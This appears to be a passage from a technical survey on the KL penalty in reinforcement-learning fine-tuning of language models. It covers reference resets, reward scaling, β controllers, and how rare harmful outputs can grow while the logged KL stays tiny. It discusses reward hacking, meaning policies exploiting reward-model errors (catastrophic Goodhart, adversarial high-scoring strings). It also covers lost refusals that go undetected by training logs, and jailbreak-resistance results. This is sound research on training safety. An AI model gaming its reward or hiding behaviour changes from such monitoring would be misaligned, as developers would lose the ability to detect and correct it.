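Zhang and Ba derive how far the policy runs ahead of a moving-average reference. Consider a single direction in the space of weights. Let δ be the gap between the policy and the reference in that direction, g the gradient of the reward, α the learning rate and λ the Fisher information, so the KL between the two models is about ½λδ². If the reference updates at every step, the gap changes by this rule:

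δ_next = (η − αβλ) · δ + α · g

While g and λ stay constant, and αβλ is small enough for the updates to be stable, the gap settles at

δ = α · g / (1 − η + αβλ)

The logged KL therefore depends on how fast the policy is moving, and it stops growing even if the policy keeps moving.

With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy comes to rest at a gap from the reference where the penalty's gradient balances the reward's. With a moving average, the policy can rest only where its weights equal the reference's. The penalty's gradient is zero there, so the reward's gradient must be zero too. In this model, a moving average therefore leaves the policy with the same resting points as training with no penalty. It affects how quickly the policy reaches a resting point, and perhaps which one it reaches.

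Comparing logs can be misleading, as a numerical example shows. In this example, η is 0.99, αβλ is 0.01, and we choose g so that training with a fixed reference settles at a KL of 0.4 nats. After 1,000 steps, the formulas give the following values in nats.

| | Fixed reference | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| KL to the current reference (logged) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| KL to the original model | 0.4 | 11 |

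The run with the moving average has the lower logged KL, but it ends about 28 times as far from the original model. The calculation exaggerates the effect for most real runs, because the reward's gradient usually shrinks as the policy improves. The approximation for the KL is also rough at 11 nats. In short runs, the starting weights remain a large part of the average, so the reference stays closer to the original model.

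### Why developers move the reference

A fixed reference can hold back a policy that has already surpassed it. For example, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that their initial KL constraint slowed a model's switch from reasoning in English to reasoning in Thai. A model cannot make that switch while staying close to a reference that reasons in English.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a β of 0.0001. They observed that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss, so the policy changed less and less. When they simply extended their first run, its score on Codeforces, a set of problems from programming contests, dropped sharply. At other times, progress stalled while the KL suddenly rose.

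To fix this, they reset both the reference model and the state of the optimiser, which holds running averages of past gradients. The second run kept the settings of the first, and validation scores improved again. The full training took eight runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. The final model gained 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over the starting model. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format.

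It is hard to tell how much the new reference contributed, because each hard reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and later runs changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt or the maximum response length. The β/n result does not explain the gains either. Under the stated objective, a β of 0.0001 lets a reward gap of one unit multiply the odds by exp(10,000) in a single stage. The optimum is therefore almost unconstrained before any reset, and the length of training and the other settings probably limited the policy more than the penalty did.

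The KL spikes are also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues estimated the KL with k3, which reached about 500,000 for a single refusal in the earlier example. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes such unlikely tokens more common. Even at a β of 0.0001, one token with a k3 estimate of 500,000 would add 50 to the loss before averaging over the batch. A few such tokens could explain how such a small penalty came to dominate, without a large change in the true KL.

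Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a new reference more directly in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its score on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140. They then continued training from this checkpoint, using it as the reference, with four values of β. The score eventually collapsed at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while at 1.0 it stayed stable but stopped improving. The pattern was the same with k2 and k3 in the loss. With the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

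The better reference helped, but with a KL penalty alone it either delayed the decline or stopped the policy from learning. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty. Their method, ARMOR, adds one correct response from the reference to each group of training responses and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. Their comparison of reset schedules is about this kind of anchor, so it is only indirect evidence about a KL penalty.

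With the 7-billion-parameter model and DAPO, resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher scores than never resetting. Resetting every 160 steps raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0%. The benefit did not appear when Huang and colleagues combined ARMOR with a different algorithm, where the runs with and without resets all scored close to or above 41.6%.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting the reference to the latest policy at every step produced quick early gains and then instability. A reference that always equals the latest policy no longer constrains it, which fits the instability. Resetting at every step for the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing the reference avoided this problem, and both schedules reached 48.1%, compared with 37.0% before ARMOR.

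The cleanest comparison comes from Zhang and Ba, who replaced GRPO's fixed reference model with a moving average. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 31.2% to 34.8%, with k3 as the KL estimator in both cases. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. On OlympiadBench, the largest set of competition problems among the six, it rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. The model also solved a larger share of problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the gain did not come from giving a narrower range of answers.

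A moving average alone is not enough. WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving average with a sequence-level KL penalty, reached only 10.6% on the question-answering datasets. Zhang and Ba attribute the difference to the token-level penalty, which worked better in their experiments for long responses with reliable rewards.

Moving references predate these studies. Zhang and Ba trace the moving average to deep Q-learning, a method for training game-playing agents. It keeps training targets stable by using a slowly changing copy of the network. They name TR-DPO and WARP, both from 2024, as earlier uses of the moving average in language-model alignment. Huang and colleagues credit periodic updates of the reference to the 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with a β of 0.001.

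### What a later reference no longer preserves

A KL penalty measured against the starting model preserves that model's useful habits, such as refusing dangerous requests, along with its weaknesses. Once the reference is reset to the current policy, the penalty preserves whatever the policy does at that point, even if it has already lost some of those habits.

An original model might refuse a dangerous request half the time, and training on other tasks might lower this to 5%. With the original as the reference, a return to 50% would bring the penalty on this request back to zero. If the developer resets the reference at 5%, a return to 50% would instead raise the penalty from zero to 0.83 nats, so the penalty would discourage the model from recovering the lost refusals.

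Huang and colleagues also started ARMOR from step 200, after the model's score had declined. The model recovered, but its best score was well below that of the run from step 140. This suggests that the quality of the new reference matters. However, the two runs also started from different weights, so the gap does not measure the effect of the reference alone.

Developers decide when to reset the reference based on the scores they track. Liu and colleagues tracked mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and a logic puzzle, along with KL, entropy and response length. A drop in refusals could go unnoticed in all of these measurements and become part of the new reference. Liu and colleagues report no safety tests and do not give the KL between the final model and the starting checkpoint. The comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and Ba are also based on task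 scores. These studies support replacing the reference to keep a model learning, but they do not establish how much of its earlier behaviour survives.

A developer who wants both continued learning and a limit on the total can penalise both KLs, with a coefficient β_m for the moving reference and β_f for the fixed one. At the optimum, each stage combines the previous policy and the original model, then favours high rewards as before. After n stages, the policy is

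π_n ∝ π_ref · exp((1 − wⁿ) · r/β_f), where w = β_m/(β_m + β_f)

The factor 1 − wⁿ never exceeds 1, so the policy cannot pass the optimum of a single stage at β_f, however many times the reference is reset. With β_m at 0.1 and β_f at 0.02, five stages bring the exponent to 60% of its value at that optimum. With the moving penalty alone, five stages would reach the optimum and a sixth would pass it. The formula assumes correct gradients and full training at every stage, and the limit is useful only if β_f is large enough that the single-stage optimum is acceptable.

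The total KL from the original model is easier to measure than to limit. The developer can keep the original weights and, before each reset, use them to score a sample of the current policy's responses. The average k1 on this sample estimates the total. k3 is a poor choice because the two models may be far apart. Running safety tests on the policy at the same point would reveal lost refusals while the previous reference is still available.

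## How the penalty coefficient is chosen

The best policy depends on the reward r and the penalty coefficient β only through their ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05 can therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a negligible one with another. Training code also often rescales the reward before applying β.

### The unit of the reward

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes how strong the penalty is relative to the rewards. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which left the penalty's relative strength unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues also scaled the scores to a variance of 1, which changed the penalty's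 relative strength.

Stiennon and colleagues' reward is measured in log-odds, since the difference between two summaries' rewards predicts the log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. If the difference is 0.5, labellers should prefer the higher-reward summary about 62% of the time. The main runs used a β of 0.05. With that β, the optimal policy's odds of producing the higher-reward summary rather than the other are exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, times the reference model's. With a β of 1, the factor would be 1.6, which equals the odds that a labeller prefers that summary.

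For a rough idea of the KL that a given β allows, suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread as it was. The KL from the reference is then

KL = σ²/(2β²)

so halving β quadruples the KL. With σ at 1, the formula gives these values:

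| β | Rise in average reward (standard deviations) | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 |

Keeping the KL divergence within 0.02 nats, so that no event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, therefore requires a β of about 5. The bottom two rows are unrealistic as predictions, since real rewards rarely extend 10 or 50 standard deviations above their average. At those values of β, the optimum appears to lie well beyond what training can reach, so the learning rate and the length of the run probably limit the policy more than β does.

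*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) derives a matching relation for the damage that later fine-tuning can do. When ρ is small, fine-tuning that moves a policy by at most ρ nats can lower the expected reward by about √(2ρ · Var(r)). If the variance is 1 and ρ is 0.02, the drop is 0.2 standard deviations, as in the top row of the table.

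### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

When training code divides the reward by its standard deviation σ but does not scale the KL term, the coefficient in raw reward units is βσ. If σ is 5, a configured β of 0.1 acts like 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues divided by the same standard deviation for every prompt, measured on the reference policy's samples. This kept the meaning of β steady in their online runs, where they retrained the reward model 19 times after policy training began.

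GRPO instead uses a separate σ for each prompt. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) states its objective with the raw reward, but its training formula divides the reward by σ and leaves the KL term undivided. The configured KL coefficient is therefore not the coefficient in the stated objective.

For right-or-wrong rewards, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 at a success rate p of 2%, so the KL penalty is about seven times weaker than β implies. Suppose β is 1 and the reference solves a problem 2% of the time. Under the stated objective, the best policy solves it 5.3% of the time, at a KL of 0.019 nats. With the reward divided by σ, very large groups and a correct KL gradient, training settles at a success rate of about 20% and a KL of 0.30 nats.

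The factor is smaller for groups of realistic size. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer. As Ramesh and colleagues point out, the rewards in such a group provide no gradient, because they all equal the mean. A KL term in the loss still acts. If one of the eight answers is right, the group's σ is 0.33 rather than 0.14. Averaged over all groups, the KL penalty is 2.6 times weaker than β implies with eight responses per prompt, 3.6 times with 16 and 5.9 times with 64. Raising the number of responses per prompt therefore loosens the constraint on hard prompts, even if β stays the same.

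Ramesh and colleagues also describe an existing remedy for the missing gradient, which discards prompts whose responses all earn the same reward and samples others. If training uses a KL penalty, this would also remove the penalty from the discarded prompts. Those prompts include problems the model always solves, where there may be established behaviour to preserve.

Dividing by σ lets a developer use one setting for rewards in different units. Kaddour gives the example of two groups with rewards of (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100), which give the same ranking and, after standardisation, produce the same update. But standardisation also hides the fact that the differences in one group were trivial.

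This matters most for rewards that vary continuously. *SAFETY INSTINCTS* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding low entropy, meaning confidence in each next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, safe refusals had an average entropy of 0.48 per token and harmful responses 1.16. A group split evenly between the two would have a σ of at least 0.34. Once nearly every response is a refusal, only small differences in confidence between refusals remain, and standardisation scales them up to the same spread as the earlier, larger differences. If σ fell to 0.03, a β of 0.001 would amount to 0.00003 in the reward's original units. With right-or-wrong rewards, the reward's gradient vanishes when every answer in the group is right.

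Sabbaghi and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the group's standard deviation, because earlier work had found that dividing biases training according to prompt difficulty. Their β therefore stays in raw reward units, as in the version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

### When averaging over length cancels

Many training objectives average over the tokens of a response. The one that Shen and colleagues use averages both the reward term and the KL term this way, dividing each token's contribution by the response's length. Length therefore does not affect the balance between the two terms, but each token in a short response counts for more than each token in a long one.

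If the code gives the whole response one reward and subtracts β times the mean KL per token, it divides the KL, but not the reward, by the response length L. The coefficient on the sequence-level KL is then β/L, so the penalty on each nat weakens as responses grow longer. With a β of 0.04, the coefficient for a 1,000-token response is 0.00004.

Averaging the reward and KL terms differently causes a less obvious problem. In the earlier batch, one response has 100 tokens and the other has 10,000. If the code averages the reward term within each response and then across the two, but averages the KL term over all 10,100 tokens, the coefficient relative to the reward term is about 0.02β on each token of the short response and about 2β on each token of the long one. The same setting therefore constrains the long response about 100 times as strongly as the short one.

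### Controllers that aim for a KL

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a target KL limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2 and updates β in proportion:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_next = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If β rises by the maximum of 2% per update, it doubles in about 35 updates and increases tenfold in about 116. The runs on writing style had roughly 1,950 batches, so β could move far from its initial value.

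An advantage of a controller over a fixed β is that the constraint doesn't depend on the unit of the reward. If every reward doubles, β ends up twice as high and the KL stays near its target.

The controller adjusts β using an estimate of the KL, so a bad estimate can leave β at the wrong value. In the earlier refusal example, the k3 estimate is usually 0.193 nats when the true KL is 0.693. If the target were 0.193, the controller would leave β unchanged even though the true KL was more than three times the target. The controller can also fail when k1 is used in the loss. The penalty then has no effect on average, so the controller could keep raising β without lowering the KL.

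A target also loosens the penalty whenever the KL stays below it. If the KL stays far below the target for 1,000 updates because the reward gives the policy little reason to change, the controller cuts β by 2% each time, leaving less than two billionths of its original value. If the policy then finds a way to exploit the reward model, the controller needs about 1,020 updates at its maximum rate to restore β. A developer who wants a ceiling rather than a target can set a fixed minimum for β.

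### What guided the published choices

Developers have mostly chosen β by how well the trained model performs. Ouyang and colleagues compared human ratings of InstructGPT models trained at different values of β. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. These models were also rewarded for predicting pretraining text, so the KL penalty still mattered even with that second safeguard.

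Two later studies chose the coefficient using other measures. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) chose 0.02 and 0.03 after a minimal search because training with those values showed some improvement on a gold reward model, which stands in for the true objective. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, tested values of β on a range of benchmarks and found that the best value varied with the reward model.

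| Work | β | What guided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, continuations | Adjusted during training | KL target of 6 or 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit posts | No criterion given with the values |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | No criterion given with the value |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Best around 0.01 to 0.02 | Human ratings |
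| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Depends on the reward model | Benchmark scores |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | 0.02 and 0.03 | Gold reward |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.001 | Resistance to jailbreaks and benchmark scores |

Work on reasoning models has tended to use smaller coefficients. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, Liu and colleagues used 0.0001, and DAPO has no KL penalty. In Huang and colleagues' stability tests, by contrast, only a coefficient of 1 prevented collapse.

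A larger β in the table does not necessarily mean a tighter constraint, because the rewards differ in scale and the responses differ in length. Of the researchers in the table, only Shen and colleagues weighed β against a measure of safety. Choosing the β that gives the best ratings or benchmark scores is sensible for those purposes, but those results do not show that other behaviour stayed the same.

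A β of 0.1 is in the upper part of the published range, but Ziegler and colleagues' news summarization model still changed a lot when trained with it. The original model began its summary with the article's first three words 10.4% of the time, and the trained model did so 77.6% of the time. A change of that size requires an average KL of at least 1.25 nats. The trained model had largely learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the article 98% of the time.

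The change was partly an improvement. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model to be accurate, compared with six of 30 from the original. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The penalty did not prevent this large change, which the labellers happened to reward.

### Whether a penalty does more than early stopping

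*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found in 2022 that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL. If that held in every setting, β would only determine where training stops on a fixed curve of gold reward against KL. A developer could then get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and keeping the checkpoint with the desired KL.

Stopping optimisation at the right point matters a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from an over-optimised model at a KL of 250. Their task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so if its summaries kept to that limit, the model would have diverged from its reference by more than 5 nats per token.

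The best value of the penalty coefficient β also depends on the quality of the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, overall performance fell sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance held up better and reached a higher level at a smaller β. The paper attributes this to larger reward models being harder to over-optimise. A β copied from another project may therefore be too low if the new reward model is weaker.

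Early stopping cannot replace the KL penalty when a model fails to learn without it. Kaddour also tried GRPO on the sequence-reversal task. With seven tokens, the error rate was 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one. With eight tokens, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. Kaddour calls the KL term GRPO's main stabiliser when rewards are sparse. This is a toy task, and some mathematics runs succeed without a penalty, so the result does not apply to every model.

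The 2022 comparison also measured only reward. Two policies can have the same reward and the same KL but still differ in how often they give each of several answers with equal rewards. Under a KL penalty, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of those answers, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. Stopping an unpenalised run early does not guarantee this.

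In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this property in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The reward depended only on a token's class, and the original model preferred some tokens to others within each class. With a β of 0.04 or more, trained models closely reproduced these preferences. Without a penalty, policy-gradient training in the simpler artificial setting made the model choose a single token from each class, regardless of the preceding text.

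In theory, any β above zero should preserve a model's original preferences among equally rewarded outputs. In practice, GRPO began to preserve them at a β somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. Li and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps and averaged over three random seeds, so the threshold may differ in longer runs or larger models. They also report that open language models trained with GRPO returned to their original preferences with a penalty and moved away from them without one.

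When β is very small, the KL penalty preserves the original model's ratio between two kinds of answer only if both earn exactly the same reward. Suppose that a model gives nine correct, polite answers to a question for every correct but rude one. If tone does not affect the reward, the penalty preserves this ratio. If rude answers earn 0.01 more, perhaps because they are shorter, their odds rise by a factor of only about 1.1 when β is 0.1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.001.

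### Sweeps that measure more than reward

The best value of β often depends on which ability is tested. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, lowering β improved scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended answers, but reduced them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval scores probably rose because GPT-4 judged the answers and its preferences had also supplied the training data for the reward models. A developer who tuned β on AlpacaEval alone would have chosen a weaker penalty than one who also tested mathematics.

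In Shen and colleagues' sweep, a looser penalty made a model safer on the main test. This test measured the share of attacks the model resisted, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods, which are ways of prompting a model to comply with harmful requests.

| β | Attacks resisted | Successful attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 3 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 9 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 17 |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 64 |

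The highest β, 0.001, allowed about 21 times as many successful attacks as the lowest. Its result matches that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, which resisted 84.3% of attacks. A larger β kept the policy closer to its starting point, as the penalty is meant to do, but here that starting point was less safe.

At the loosest setting, scores fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.7 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to refusal patterns. The model scored best on both tests at a β of 0.005, where it still resisted 98.3% of attacks. They also observed that models trained with their method sometimes began to refuse harmless questions as safety levelled off, which a test consisting only of attacks would not detect.

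The safety gain came from the direction of the reward. When Shen and colleagues reversed the reward in a separate experiment, the Llama model learned to be less confident, and the share of attacks it resisted fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. They did not repeat the sweep with this reward, but a looser penalty would presumably have let the share fall further. A large β limits the reward's effect on safety, whether good or bad, so a developer who does not know which effect the reward has cannot infer the safer β from its size.

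### Training with β at zero

Li and colleagues say that most current training recipes set β to zero. Even without the penalty, the policy need not move far. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the closest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of −ln p from the reference. That is 0.11 nats for a problem the reference solves 90% of the time, and 3.9 nats for one it solves 2% of the time. In on-policy training, the rewards also stop pushing the policy to move once every sampled answer in a group is right, because they are then equal.

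Training does not necessarily find the solution closest to the reference. If the reference spreads its correct answers evenly over ten phrasings and the policy settles on one of them, the KL rises by another ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Li and colleagues' unpenalised models similarly chose one token from each class. Most of the information behind the lost preferences survived inside the network, but the models stopped using it in their choices. In every transformer run without weight decay, a technique that steadily shrinks the weights, the part of this information that helps to predict the next token remained more than 90% as readable from the model's activations as before.

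Evidence from larger models suggests that ordinary fine-tuning settings limit how far a model moves, though the distance is not always short. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained five models for safety (four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Mistral model), then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with no regulariser. They used three learning rates and one or two passes through the data. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In most settings, the fine-tuned model ended within 0.3 nats per token of the model before fine-tuning.

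Both the safety and the helpfulness scores declined as the KL grew, though less in larger models, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. Over a 200-token answer, that adds up to 60 nats, which is far too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. The experiment shows that fine-tuning without a penalty often stays within a limited range of KL values, but serious damage can occur inside that range.

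When β is zero, training does not require loading the reference model, so the log may not include KL, although the developer can still measure it afterwards. The developer could find out what a penalty would have preserved by training several short runs at different values of β and testing each for refusals and general ability as well as reward.

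## Large changes in rare outputs at a small KL

An output that used to appear once in a million responses can become a thousand times as common at a policy-to-reference KL of only 0.006 nats, even if the developer measures the KL exactly, penalises it with the right gradient and keeps the reference fixed. The KL averages log ratios over the policy's own responses, so an output that makes up 0.1% of those responses gets only 0.1% of the weight.

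### The least KL that a rare event costs

Let A be an event, such as a response that contains a working exploit, with probability q under the reference and α under the policy. The KL splits into a part for how often A happens and a part for how the two models differ within each case:

KL(π‖π_ref) = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)) + α · KL_A + (1 − α) · KL_other

KL_A compares the two models' distributions over the responses in A, and KL_other does the same for all other responses. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the policy multiplies the probability of every response in A by α/q and that of every other response by (1 − α)/(1 − q). The first two terms therefore sum to the smallest KL that can move the event's probability from q to α.

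The table gives this minimum in nats. These values and the other worked examples below are calculated from the formula, not measured in a training run.

| Probability under the reference | Raised to 0.1% | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.036 | 0.60 |
| One in a million | 0.0059 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
| One in a billion | 0.013 | 0.15 | 1.75 |

When the event's new probability α is small but much larger than its original probability q, the minimum KL is close to α · (ln(α/q) − 1). This is roughly proportional to α but grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. Raising an event's probability to 0.1% takes only about twice as much KL if the event starts out a thousand times rarer.

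The smallest change in the middle row matters at the scale at which people use language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It produces one harmful output a day on average. A KL of 0.0059 nats is enough to raise that average to a thousand a day.

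The formula is tighter than Pinsker's inequality, which does not depend on q and would allow a rise of 5.4 percentage points at 0.0059 nats. But the formula still allows rare events to become much more common at KLs that developers accept. At 0.02 nats, a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 0.29% of responses. It can rise to 14% at 1.5 nats, which is roughly what the logged KL in Latif and colleagues' GRPO run could add up to over a response, and to 48% at Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats.

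The penalty does discourage such a change. At the optimum, a reward advantage of Δ multiplies an output's odds by exp(Δ/β), so raising an output's probability from one in a million to 0.1% requires an advantage of 6.9β. That is 0.69 when β is 0.1 and 0.14 when β is 0.02. If the output has that advantage, the optimal policy makes the change despite the penalty, and the total KL stays small because the output is still uncommon.

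### Rare prompts

A policy can also change completely on a few prompts and not at all on the rest. If a class of prompts makes up a fraction ρ of the total, and the policy always does something on them that the reference did with probability q, the KL is ln(1/q) on each of those prompts. Averaged over all prompts, it is

ρ · ln(1/q)

If training raises the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to certainty on a class of prompts that makes up one in a thousand, the KL averaged over all prompts can be as low as 0.014 nats. Anyone who sends a prompt from that class will still see the model behave completely differently than it did before training.

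A fixed penalty constrains the policy as strongly on rare prompts as on common ones, because reward and KL are averaged over prompts in the same way. With β at 0.1, the behaviour needs a reward advantage of about 1.4 to reach a probability of 50% in either case. A KL target offers less protection, because a controller that adjusts β based on the average KL would barely change it after a reversal on one prompt in a thousand.

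### What the training log shows

Suppose the probability of an output rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and nothing else about the policy changes. The true KL is then 0.0059. A batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing no such output, in which case the k1 estimate of the KL is about −0.001 and the k3 estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the batch contains exactly one, the k1 estimate is 0.026 and the k3 estimate is 0.023, both about four times the true value.

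Neither reading would stand out in a real log. In Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the k1 average over 512 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, about 27 times the KL of 0.0059 that this change produces. Even a perfect estimator would not help much, since few developers would worry about a KL that small.

The Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, would return 0.0059 in every batch if the first token alone determined whether the response was the rare output. If the rare output instead requires several unlikely tokens in a row, much of the KL comes from positions that few responses reach, and the estimator usually misses that part.

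Changes that affect only rare prompts are even harder to detect. A batch of 256 responses may cover only 16 prompts, with 16 responses sampled for each. If the affected class makes up one prompt in a thousand, 98% of such batches contain none of it, and no estimator can detect the change from those batches.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

Developers hope that a policy close to the reference cannot exploit errors in the reward very much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can be completely wrong. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward's error. The result depends on how quickly very large values become rare under the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise.

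If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any limit ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL below ε. One construction uses a threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of responses with a reward above t to c/t, scaling them all up by the same factor, and scales down the rest. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now has a reward above t. The KL is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q), where q is the reference's probability of producing a response with a reward above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls towards zero as t increases.

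For example, suppose that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy probability | Rise in average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | About 15 | 0.0024 |

The policy in the bottom row gets its whole gain from one response in 10,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ln(1/q) is about t²/2, so the KL is about ct/2 and grows with the threshold t.

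Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models. The reward depends only on the complete response, so a policy can raise the probability of every response with a reward above t by the same factor, and this determines its next-token probabilities. They also prove that if the true utility is light-tailed, the policy's average utility must approach the reference model's as the KL approaches zero. So when only the error is heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the model becomes no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

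### When the KL penalty is enough

The picture changes if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other. In that case, Kwa and colleagues prove, the average true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls, provided the utility itself has no upper bound. The factor that the optimal policy applies to each response shows why:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

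When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy favours useful responses exactly as it would with a perfect reward. The error only adds to the KL. If V and X are both normal with variance 1 and β is 1, the true utility rises by 1 at a KL of 1 nat. Without the error, the same rise would require 0.5 nats.

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker assumptions that seem sufficient don't guarantee that true utility keeps improving. Kwa and colleagues consider an error that averages zero at every level of utility, but is large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher reward stops improving true utility. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation found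 a decline even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

Their evidence on the tails comes from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

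### Gibberish is expensive and plausible harm is cheap

To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for token strings that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A policy that used this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

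In this example the KL penalty works as intended. Adversarial strings look like random characters, and a language model assigns them a near-zero probability, so even occasional use produces a large KL. Using the string in 1% of responses produces a KL of 13.35 nats. At the same frequency, an output with a reference probability of one in a million produces only 0.082 nats, about 160 times less. A KL of 13.35 nats would be enough to raise that output to more than 97% of responses.

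Many harmful outputs need less KL to become common because they are ordinary, fluent text. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

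An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per request it had many chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. If it did so once in every 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The share of requests with any flagged answer was much lower for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its answers.

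Many of these models therefore give a harmful answer a probability of about one in 10,000 or higher on a given request. If such a model served as the reference, a policy could raise that probability to 10% with a KL of 0.60 nats on that request. A KL penalty is good at keeping text fluent, but it protects much less against unwanted text that a person might plausibly write. The sign error at OpenAI, which produced a fluent model that wrote only explicit text, is an extreme case of this weakness.

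### Whether training would find these policies

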